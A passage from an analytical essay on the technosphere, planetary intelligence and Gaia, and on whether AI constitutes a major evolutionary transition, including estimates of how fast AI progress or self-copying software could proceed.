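- provision: the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and function.

An electricity grid illustrates most of these rules. A customer deals with switches, bills and perhaps a visiting engineer, but never with the grid as a whole. If she dislikes how the company runs it, turning off her lights will have no noticeable effect. Yet her job probably helps to keep the wider system going, and the grid supplies the heat and light that keep her fit for work.

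The control rule comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A caretaker who has only a heater can keep a building comfortable in winter but not in a heatwave. Haff reasons that the technosphere has kept running for years although nobody understands how it works as a whole, so it probably has more behaviors than anyone knows about or could regulate. He concludes that it is largely beyond human control.

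Haff's rules don't fully support that conclusion, because they mostly limit individuals, and institutions can do things that no individual can. For example, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, after scientists found that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Haff could answer that governments belong to the technosphere, so the technosphere regulated itself. But then "beyond human control" would mean only that nobody controls the system from outside, and people could still have a good deal of control from inside it.

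Haff also holds that every system has an intrinsic purpose, its own survival, though he adds that this doesn't imply consciousness. "Purpose" is a misleading word for this. A hurricane's winds help it keep drawing heat from the sea, and storms that don't do this fade, but we needn't suppose that a hurricane is trying to survive.

Haff argues in his rules of performance and provision that the technosphere has to keep people alive because it depends on their work. He doesn't discuss what this implies for AI. If machines did that work, physical necessity would no longer guarantee that people were provided for, and they would have to rely on laws, votes and one another's goodwill.

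Haff worries about energy because he thinks that improving people's lives and preparing for disasters such as pandemics require ever more of it, but that no system can increase its energy use forever. Growth also has side effects, such as cyber weapons and climate change, which may eventually arrive faster than people can adjust. He suggests steering growth towards medicine and removing carbon from the air, at least in the short run. He reports that critics find his physical view incompatible with humanitarian ideas of sustainable development.

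### Mass and electricity

Elhacham and colleagues (2020) estimated that the mass of human-made objects overtook the mass of all living things in about 2020, give or take six years, when each was roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes. In 1900, human-made mass was about 3 percent of living mass. These estimates exclude waste and the water in living things. Including the water would move the crossover date into the 2030s.

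Most human-made mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, so AI has contributed almost nothing to it. Elhacham and colleagues also use different categories from Haff. They count a cow as living mass, while he would put it in the technosphere.

Data centres are a better guide to the physical size of computing. The International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. That is about half the share Gillings and colleagues gave in 2016, so their figure was probably too high or covered more equipment. The agency projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, which would mean growth of nearly 15 percent a year. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so data centres accounted for roughly 0.3 percent of energy use in 2024, and AI for only part of that.

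### Five properties and four stages

These figures show how large the technosphere is, but not whether it regulates anything. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, ask whether a whole planet could be intelligent. They define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on a planetary scale, in a way that forms part of how the planet's systems work. They expect such a planet to have five properties:

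- emergence: the whole behaves in ways that nobody could predict from its parts alone;
- networks: information flows through the links between living things, technology, air, water and rock;
- semantic information: some of what flows has meaning for whatever receives it, as a trail of sugar does for a hungry bacterium;
- complex adaptation: many partly independent agents produce large patterns, which in turn change how the agents behave;
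- autopoiesis, or self-production: the system keeps making the things it needs in order to continue, as a cell makes the membrane that holds it together.

Frank and colleagues combine these properties with a history of the Earth in four stages.

| Stage | When on Earth | What happens | Effect on the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Before about 2.5 billion years ago | Life has only weak effects on the planet | Little oxygen |
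| Mature biosphere | From about 2.5 billion years ago | Life and the planet's chemistry strongly affect each other | Plentiful oxygen |
| Immature technosphere | Now | Technology changes the planet by accident | CFCs, and more carbon dioxide and methane |
| Mature technosphere | Not yet reached | Civilisation deliberately keeps itself and the biosphere stable | Gases stay at levels that suit both |

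Frank and colleagues place the present Earth in the third stage because industrial civilisation undermines the conditions it depends on. It already has networks, meaningful information and complex adaptation, but it lacks self-maintenance. For example, people now move about 8 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, compared with a natural flow of about 1.1 million, though no one set out to change the planet's phosphorus cycle. They therefore rate today's Earth as less intelligent, in their sense, than it was before industrialisation.

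They illustrate the instability with a ratio from a model of a civilisation and its climate:

γ = t_growth / t_climate = S × P × N / (B × ΔT)

Here S is how much the planet warms per unit of carbon dioxide, P is the carbon dioxide each person produces a year, and N is the largest population the planet can support. B is the birth rate without help from technology, and ΔT is the warming the civilisation can tolerate. S × P × N is the yearly warming from a population of N, so dividing ΔT by it gives the time before the climate becomes intolerable. If B is 2 percent a year, the time for growth is 50 years, and if emissions would use up the tolerable warming in 25 years, γ is 2.

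When γ is above 1, the population changes the climate faster than it can safely absorb the consequences. In one simulation, which began with the atmosphere of 1850, warming stopped population growth around the year 2800, and the population halved within three centuries. The date isn't a forecast, but the formula shows what would help. For example, halving each person's emissions would halve γ.

The ranking of the four stages is much less exact than this formula. Frank and colleagues sketched the levels of each property without measuring them, and describe some of their examples as highly speculative. One is the idea that the ozone layer acts like a membrane around the biosphere. Living things produce the oxygen from which the layer forms, and it filters the sunlight that reaches them, but it can protect life without life having any knowledge of it.

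### One planet without offspring

Frank and colleagues suggest that the move to planetary intelligence would be a major transition in evolution, and that people are partway through it. In their view, people have already given up some individuality but don't yet act for the collective good. They add that people, presumably unlike the cells that formed the first animals, have some awareness of what is happening.

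A new way of storing and transmitting information could arise on a single planet, because many families, societies or AI models could use it. But the transition would then occur in those lineages, not in the planet as a whole. Like the noosphere, the planet currently has no rivals or offspring, so it can't become a new evolutionary individual. A civilisation that seeded another world with its organisms and machines would give the Earth its first offspring. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that making a lifeless world habitable could take up to a thousand years, if it is possible at all.

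Biologists raised the same objection to the Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s. The hypothesis held that life keeps the Earth habitable by regulating conditions such as temperature. In one proposed mechanism, ocean algae release a gas that helps clouds form. If warming led the algae to release more gas, the extra cloud would reflect sunlight and cool the sea.

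Early critics of the Gaia hypothesis included the molecular biologist Ford Doolittle in 1981 and Dawkins in 1982, according to Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* Mammals evolved temperature control because those that overheated left fewer young, but there was never a population of Earths in which the badly regulated ones did so. Selection among algae favours whatever helps those algae, and any benefit to the planet is a by-product. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, compare this to an earthworm's burrowing, which increases plant diversity but did not evolve for that reason.

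Natural selection on organisms can regulate a planet as a by-product. In 1983 Lovelock and Andrew Watson published Daisyworld, a model of a planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, so they spread when the planet is cold, which warms it. White daisies reflect sunlight, so they spread when the planet is hot, which cools it. The temperature therefore stays fairly steady as the sun brightens, although selection acts only on the daisies. Hermida and Okasha note that the same kind of link between life and environment can also make conditions less stable. Either way, the planet itself has not evolved an adaptation.

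### Selection by persistence

Doolittle later changed his mind about Gaia. He now argues that natural selection can act through survival alone, without reproduction. Suppose that 1,000 planets have life, and that organisms on half of them recycle nutrients well. Those biospheres have a 90 percent chance of surviving each 100 million years, and the others have a 50 percent chance. After a billion years, about 174 of the good recyclers would remain, and probably one or none of the others. Good recycling would have become almost universal among the surviving biospheres, although no planet had reproduced.

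This process is weaker than ordinary selection because deaths can remove variants but can't multiply a successful one. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out that it may therefore only sort existing differences. Doolittle's version addresses this limit partly by letting evolution among organisms supply new traits while the biosphere persists.

Hermida and Okasha accept that survival can act as selection within a population, but they object to extending the idea to a single case. If there had only ever been one planet, its survival could be luck, and there would be no less successful planets to compare it with. Arthur and Wilkinson, who defend Gaia, similarly argue that persistence in its simplest form explains only that the Earth must have suitable properties, because otherwise nobody would be here to ask about them.

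In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) looks to the distant past for the population that natural selection of a biosphere would require. All known life descends from one ancestral kind of cell, which must have had competitors whose descendants died out. He suggests that this cell's descendants lasted partly because they diversified, exchanged genes and could eat one another. On this view, today's biosphere is the lineage that survived that competition.

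The existence of rival lineages answers the objection that life never had competitors, but it gives little support to the idea that life regulates the planet. The lineages presumably shared the same oceans and air, so if one had stabilised the climate, the others would have benefited equally. Competition between them could explain why life is diverse and hard to wipe out, but not why the Earth's temperature suits it.

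Another proposal, sequential selection, needs only one planet because the trials happen one after another. If organisms disrupt their environment badly enough, many die out and a different community takes over, and this repeats until one lasts. A technosphere could in principle stabilize in the same way, after a series of collapses. Some people would have to survive each collapse, and the harm would be terrible.

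Arthur and Wilkinson think it doesn't matter whether biologists call persistence Darwinian, as long as it explains something. They are right about Gaia, but the label matters for claims about a major transition, because lasting a long time doesn't turn a planet into a unit that reproduces. Meynell and Lopez argue in *Gaia* that the Earth is an organism but not a Darwinian individual. AI could therefore help make the planet more like an organism without bringing about a transition in individuality.

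### What AI would add

Frank and colleagues mention AI only briefly, as something that might connect knowledge of the planet to people's behaviour. Turner (2025), in *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, likewise thinks managing the technosphere will require new technology to collect, combine and act on huge amounts of data.

AI already does some of the sensing. For example, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecasting model alongside its conventional one since February 2025. But forecasts don't change the atmosphere, and AI is not known to regulate any part of the Earth on a planetary scale. People did regulate the atmosphere on that scale when they phased out CFCs, but they did it without AI.

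*Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change* (Rillig, 2026) describes how AI agents might affect the environment. Agents could run farms by controlling water, fertiliser and robotic weeding, but an agent told to maximise profit might neglect the soil and the pollinators. Agents managing traffic could cut emissions, while others might promote a useful chemical that later built up in the environment. Nearly all of this is a forecast. The environmental effects that researchers have documented so far come mostly from the land, water and electricity that data centres use.

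An AI system that successfully regulated the climate might still not count as planetary intelligence. Frank and colleagues say that a benevolent dictator would arguably not qualify, because control would be local, and the same reasoning would exclude an AI run from one company's data centres. They also call the response to CFCs only "nascent" planetary intelligence, because individuals and governments made the decisions. That is a very high standard, since individuals and governments would also make the decisions in any realistic climate agreement.

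A regulator also needs a target. Natural selection set the body temperature of mammals, but nothing comparable has set a target for the Earth, so people would have to choose one. Frank and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose three countries must choose between cutting emissions, building sea walls and reflecting sunlight back into space. The first prefers them in that order, the second prefers walls, then reflection, then cuts, and the third prefers reflection, then cuts, then walls. Different majorities then prefer cuts to walls, walls to reflection, and reflection to cuts. Even if an AI system could predict the effects of all three policies perfectly, the countries would still have to choose among them.

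## What the transition framings predict about the speed of AI progress

Frank and colleagues did not say when a mature technosphere would arrive. Other versions of the claim that AI is a major transition imply very different timetables. Families that inherit AI would evolve over centuries or millennia, while software that copies itself might need only months. On some charts of the history of life, the next transition already appears overdue.

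### Charts of shrinking intervals

Gillings and colleagues place digital technology at the end of a series of mostly shrinking intervals. The last column of the table compares each interval with the one before it.

| Change | Time it took | Compared with the previous interval |
|---|---|---|
| From DNA genomes to complex cells | 1 billion years | |
| From complex cells to animals with nervous systems | About 2 billion years | Twice as long |
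| From nervous systems to brains capable of language | 500 million years | 4 times shorter |
| From language to writing | 100,000 years | 5,000 times shorter |
| From writing to the printing press | 4,500 years | 22 times shorter |
| Conversion of nearly all stored information to digital form | Under 30 years | At least 150 times shorter |

The last row gives the time one change took to complete, while the other rows give the gap between two events. The gap between the printing press and the first electronic computers was about 500 years, only nine times shorter than the gap before it.

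Gillings and colleagues did not extrapolate the series. If the series is a trend, dividing the latest interval, 30 years, by any of the last three ratios in the table puts the next transition within about 16 months after their 2016 paper. A defender of the trend could nominate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in June 2017. But few people called it a major transition at the time, and almost any 16-month period in recent decades includes an event that could be nominated.

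The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known chart of this kind in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on axes marked in powers of ten, and the points fell close to a straight line. According to *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023), he also divided the history of the universe into six epochs and expected growing computer power to lead to a singularity, an irreversible turning point. He put it in 2045. The 2023 paper calls his dates obsolete because people are still far from understanding the human brain, let alone simulating it. This objection is weak because AI systems have learned to write programs without simulating a brain.

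The Russian physicist Alexander Panov fitted a similar series in which each interval is about 2.7 times shorter than the last. All the remaining intervals then add up to about 0.6 of the latest one, so if the latest lasted 50 years, infinitely many transitions would have to fit into the next 30. In Panov's series, the intervals shrink to zero early in the twenty-first century. Since infinitely many transitions can't happen, the pattern has to break down before then, but the series can't be used to predict when.

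The choice of events is a more basic problem. If a family historian records one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from ten years ago and one from last year, the intervals are 900, 90 and 9 years, and the family's history seems to speed up towards the present. An ancestor who chose events the same way in 1526 would have found the same acceleration. Kurzweil tried to avoid this problem by combining 15 lists of important events compiled by others, but modern authors wrote those lists too, and they knew far more about recent centuries than about remote ones.

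People also tend to split recent history more finely. Gillings and colleagues count writing, printing and digitisation separately, although all three happened in the last 5,500 years or so. They leave out oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which would break up one of the long early intervals, though they say their list is not exhaustive. Their own comparison of four kinds of information puts speech, writing and print in a single column. Counting that way leaves only two intervals, nearly 3.8 billion years between DNA and culture and 100,000 years between culture and digital code, and many different curves would fit them.

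Better data don't guarantee a better forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 50 years, all the rest happen in the next 50. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The world has a little over eight billion people in 2026, and its population is growing by less than 1 percent a year.

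The date when digital storage might match the information in all the DNA on Earth is also a poor deadline for a transition, because nothing in particular has to happen when the two amounts are equal.

### Growth in jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for acceleration in estimates of world economic output over two million years. Using output avoids having to choose which events are important. The best hyperbola he could fit reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10 percent on average. Two models that combined periods of steady exponential growth missed by less than 2 percent.

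The model Hanson prefers has three modes of growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each new mode was more than 100 times faster than in the last. If the next jump were of similar size, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks.

Hanson's other model fits almost as well but has four modes, the latest with a doubling time of 15 years. Under this model, output in the next mode could double in anywhere from about 18 days to four years. Across the two models, the possible dates for the jump range from 1963 to 2162.

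Hanson also checked what each model would have forecast from data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the shift to industry too late, although it estimated the speed of industrial growth almost exactly. So if a jump is coming, his estimate of the new mode's speed may be more reliable than his estimate of when it would start.

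Economic growth has not kept accelerating in recent history. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* notes that growth has been roughly constant since 1900. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by a steady amount each year rather than a steady percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year but by only 1 percent in the year after it reaches 200.

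Coefficient Giving also describes a reason growth might speed up again. In standard economic models, if machines could do nearly all human work, their output would pay for more machines and growth would become explosive. People can test this argument by checking how much human work machines can do, because it doesn't depend on a pattern in past dates.

### The pace of human generations

If humans and AI became one evolutionary individual through inherited assistants, human births would set the pace. Suppose that 1 percent of families have a kind of assistant that gives them 5 percent more surviving children than other families, and that their children always inherit it. The odds of this type are its share of families divided by everyone else's share. In each generation the odds grow by a factor of 1 + s, where s is the advantage, here 0.05. To go from 1 to 99 percent of families, the odds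 must rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is

n = ln(9,801) / ln(1.05) ≈ 188

At 28 years per generation, this takes about 5,300 years. In the first century, the favoured type would grow from 1 percent of families to about 1.2 percent.

A larger advantage would speed this up, but even if the favoured families had twice as many surviving children as everyone else, the process would still take 13 generations, or about 370 years.

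Rainey doesn't say how large he expects the advantage to be. A legislature could pass his inheritance law in a day, but selection would take many generations to make people unable to reproduce without AI.

Gillings and colleagues suggest that a symbiosis with digital technology might avoid the slow pace of natural selection. People can adopt a new assistant much faster than they can have children. But selection on human–AI pairs requires assistants to be passed down within families, which does not happen when they spread from neighbour to neighbour.

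AI-run firms could go through generations faster than families do. If each firm founded a daughter firm every three months, 188 generations would take 47 years. The pace of generations, in families or firms, doesn't limit how quickly developers can improve the AI itself.

### Software that reproduces every day

The same calculation gives a much shorter time for evolving software. If an AI system with a 5 percent advantage produced a new generation every day, it would go from 1 to 99 percent of the population in 188 days. With a new generation every hour, it would take just under eight days.

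This is only the time a useful variant takes to spread once it exists. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that useful variants might also arise more often, because evolvable AI could improve itself by design. Suppose that one random change in 10,000 is an improvement, but one designed change in 20 is. A laboratory that tried 100 random changes a day would find an improvement about every 100 days, while an AI system that designed 100 changes a day would find about five improvements daily. Luc Steels, one of the researchers behind the idea of evolvable AI, calls its potential speed "deeply alarming".

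Copying is rarely the slow part, however. A 140-gigabyte model takes about two minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but finding out whether a new version is better takes much longer. If the old version completes 50 percent of its tasks and the new one 52.5 percent, a developer would need to test each on about 6,300 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 100 copies of each version working at once on hour-long tasks, the test would take more than two and a half days. In an ecosystem scenario nobody runs such tests, but each copy still has to operate long enough for its advantage to affect how often it is copied.

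Hardware sets another limit. A program that doubled its numbers every day would fill a million machines in 20 days. After that, better variants could still replace worse ones, but the total could grow only as fast as the number of machines. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is very fast for an industry but far slower than doubling every day.

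Each machine also needs electricity. Gillings and colleagues point out that in theory a computer needs energy only to erase information, but real computers use far more than that minimum. They conclude that digital information can't keep expanding without a larger energy supply or a major technical advance.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another delay, between an improvement in AI and the faster research it makes possible. Developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help build the next one, and some of the potential gain may be lost. If that takes six months, the cycle can run only twice a year, however quickly the model's files can be copied. Improvements may also get harder to make as AI advances.

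### Measurements of current progress

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years.

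In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR calculated that AI models' time horizon, the length of tasks they complete only half the time, had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole period since 2019. Later in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated doubling times closer to four months. Progress on this measure has accelerated, but nobody can be sure whether it is still accelerating, because METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

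A doubling time of a few months doesn't mean the economy has entered one of Hanson's new modes. He notes that some part of the economy often grows much faster than the whole, but its growth almost always slows as the size of the total economy limits it. A fast-growing part very rarely pulls the rest of the economy up to its speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

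Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding staff and computing power. Such acceleration would make a fast takeoff more likely, taking AI quickly from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which is about 1 because research effort and the efficiency of training methods both roughly tripled each year;
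- the increase in research productivity from each extra point on the index, which nobody has measured well;
- the gain in ability from more efficient methods, which is about 6.5 (a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points).

The product must exceed 1, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. One point would then lead to about one more, and the process could sustain itself.

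To estimate the missing number, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still in doubt whether AI helped programmers. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point. At that rate, one point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, then 0.3, and the further gains shrink toward zero.

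The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were judging their own productivity. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise.

The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes training methods become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their 9 percent estimate. But research effort has probably been growing faster lately, which would raise the threshold. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether progress could already sustain itself.

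Developers' own figures show that AI is doing more of their research, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes. Cunningham and colleagues report several:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.
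- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

More code is not necessarily better code, and a 100-fold increase can start from a very small base, as when a share of research computing rises from 0.01 to 1 percent.

Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model has two steps that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only the second. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but speeding it up further can't bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also think AI may improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while its effect on the wider economy grows more slowly.

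None of this progress requires natural selection. Even when AI helps design its successors, developers decide which versions to keep, so the process is still a breeder scenario.

### Whether anyone could recognise a transition under way

Szathmáry thinks biologists can recognise a transition before it is complete. But *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* reports surprisingly little agreement about how such transitions unfold or what starts and ends them. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* raises the question of how to assess guesses about a higher-level organism that is only beginning to emerge.

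Transitions can be hard to date, even with good records. Today's industrial mode became the largest part of the economy in 1903 in one of Hanson's models, but not until 2020 in the other. A future jump might also give little warning. In his illustration, a new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 percent, for example from 4 percent a year to 4.24 percent. An ordinary boom could easily hide a change that small. Six years later, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

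Software evolution could also speed up with little warning. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues say that people should make claims about the timescale only with "restrained confidence", because developers disclose too little and feedback could cause sudden acceleration. Checks like those Rana and Singh propose would help, since it is easier to identify an agent that can copy itself and pass on changes than to identify when a transition begins.

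The versions also differ in what evidence would count against them.

| Version | What sets the pace | Time it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking intervals | An assumed trend in past events | Days to a few decades before the next transition | Decades without an event of a kind named in advance |
| Growth modes | Jumps in the growth of world output | A jump by 2162 at the latest | No jump by then, or a jump to a doubling time well above four years |
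| Human–AI families | Human births and the size of the advantage | Centuries to millennia | Families with one kind of assistant replacing the rest within decades by having more children |
| Evolving software | Copying, testing, hardware and energy | Months or longer, once copies spread freely | Copies that vary and spread freely for years while their inherited traits stay the same |

A chart of shrinking intervals is the hardest of these framings to refute, because its defenders can always add an event afterwards. They could make it testable by stating now what the next event would look like and when it should happen. The human–AI version makes a clearer prediction, though nobody alive today will see the change completed. If nearly everyone depends on AI by 2050, it will be because people adopted it, since one generation is far too short for selection among families to have that effect.
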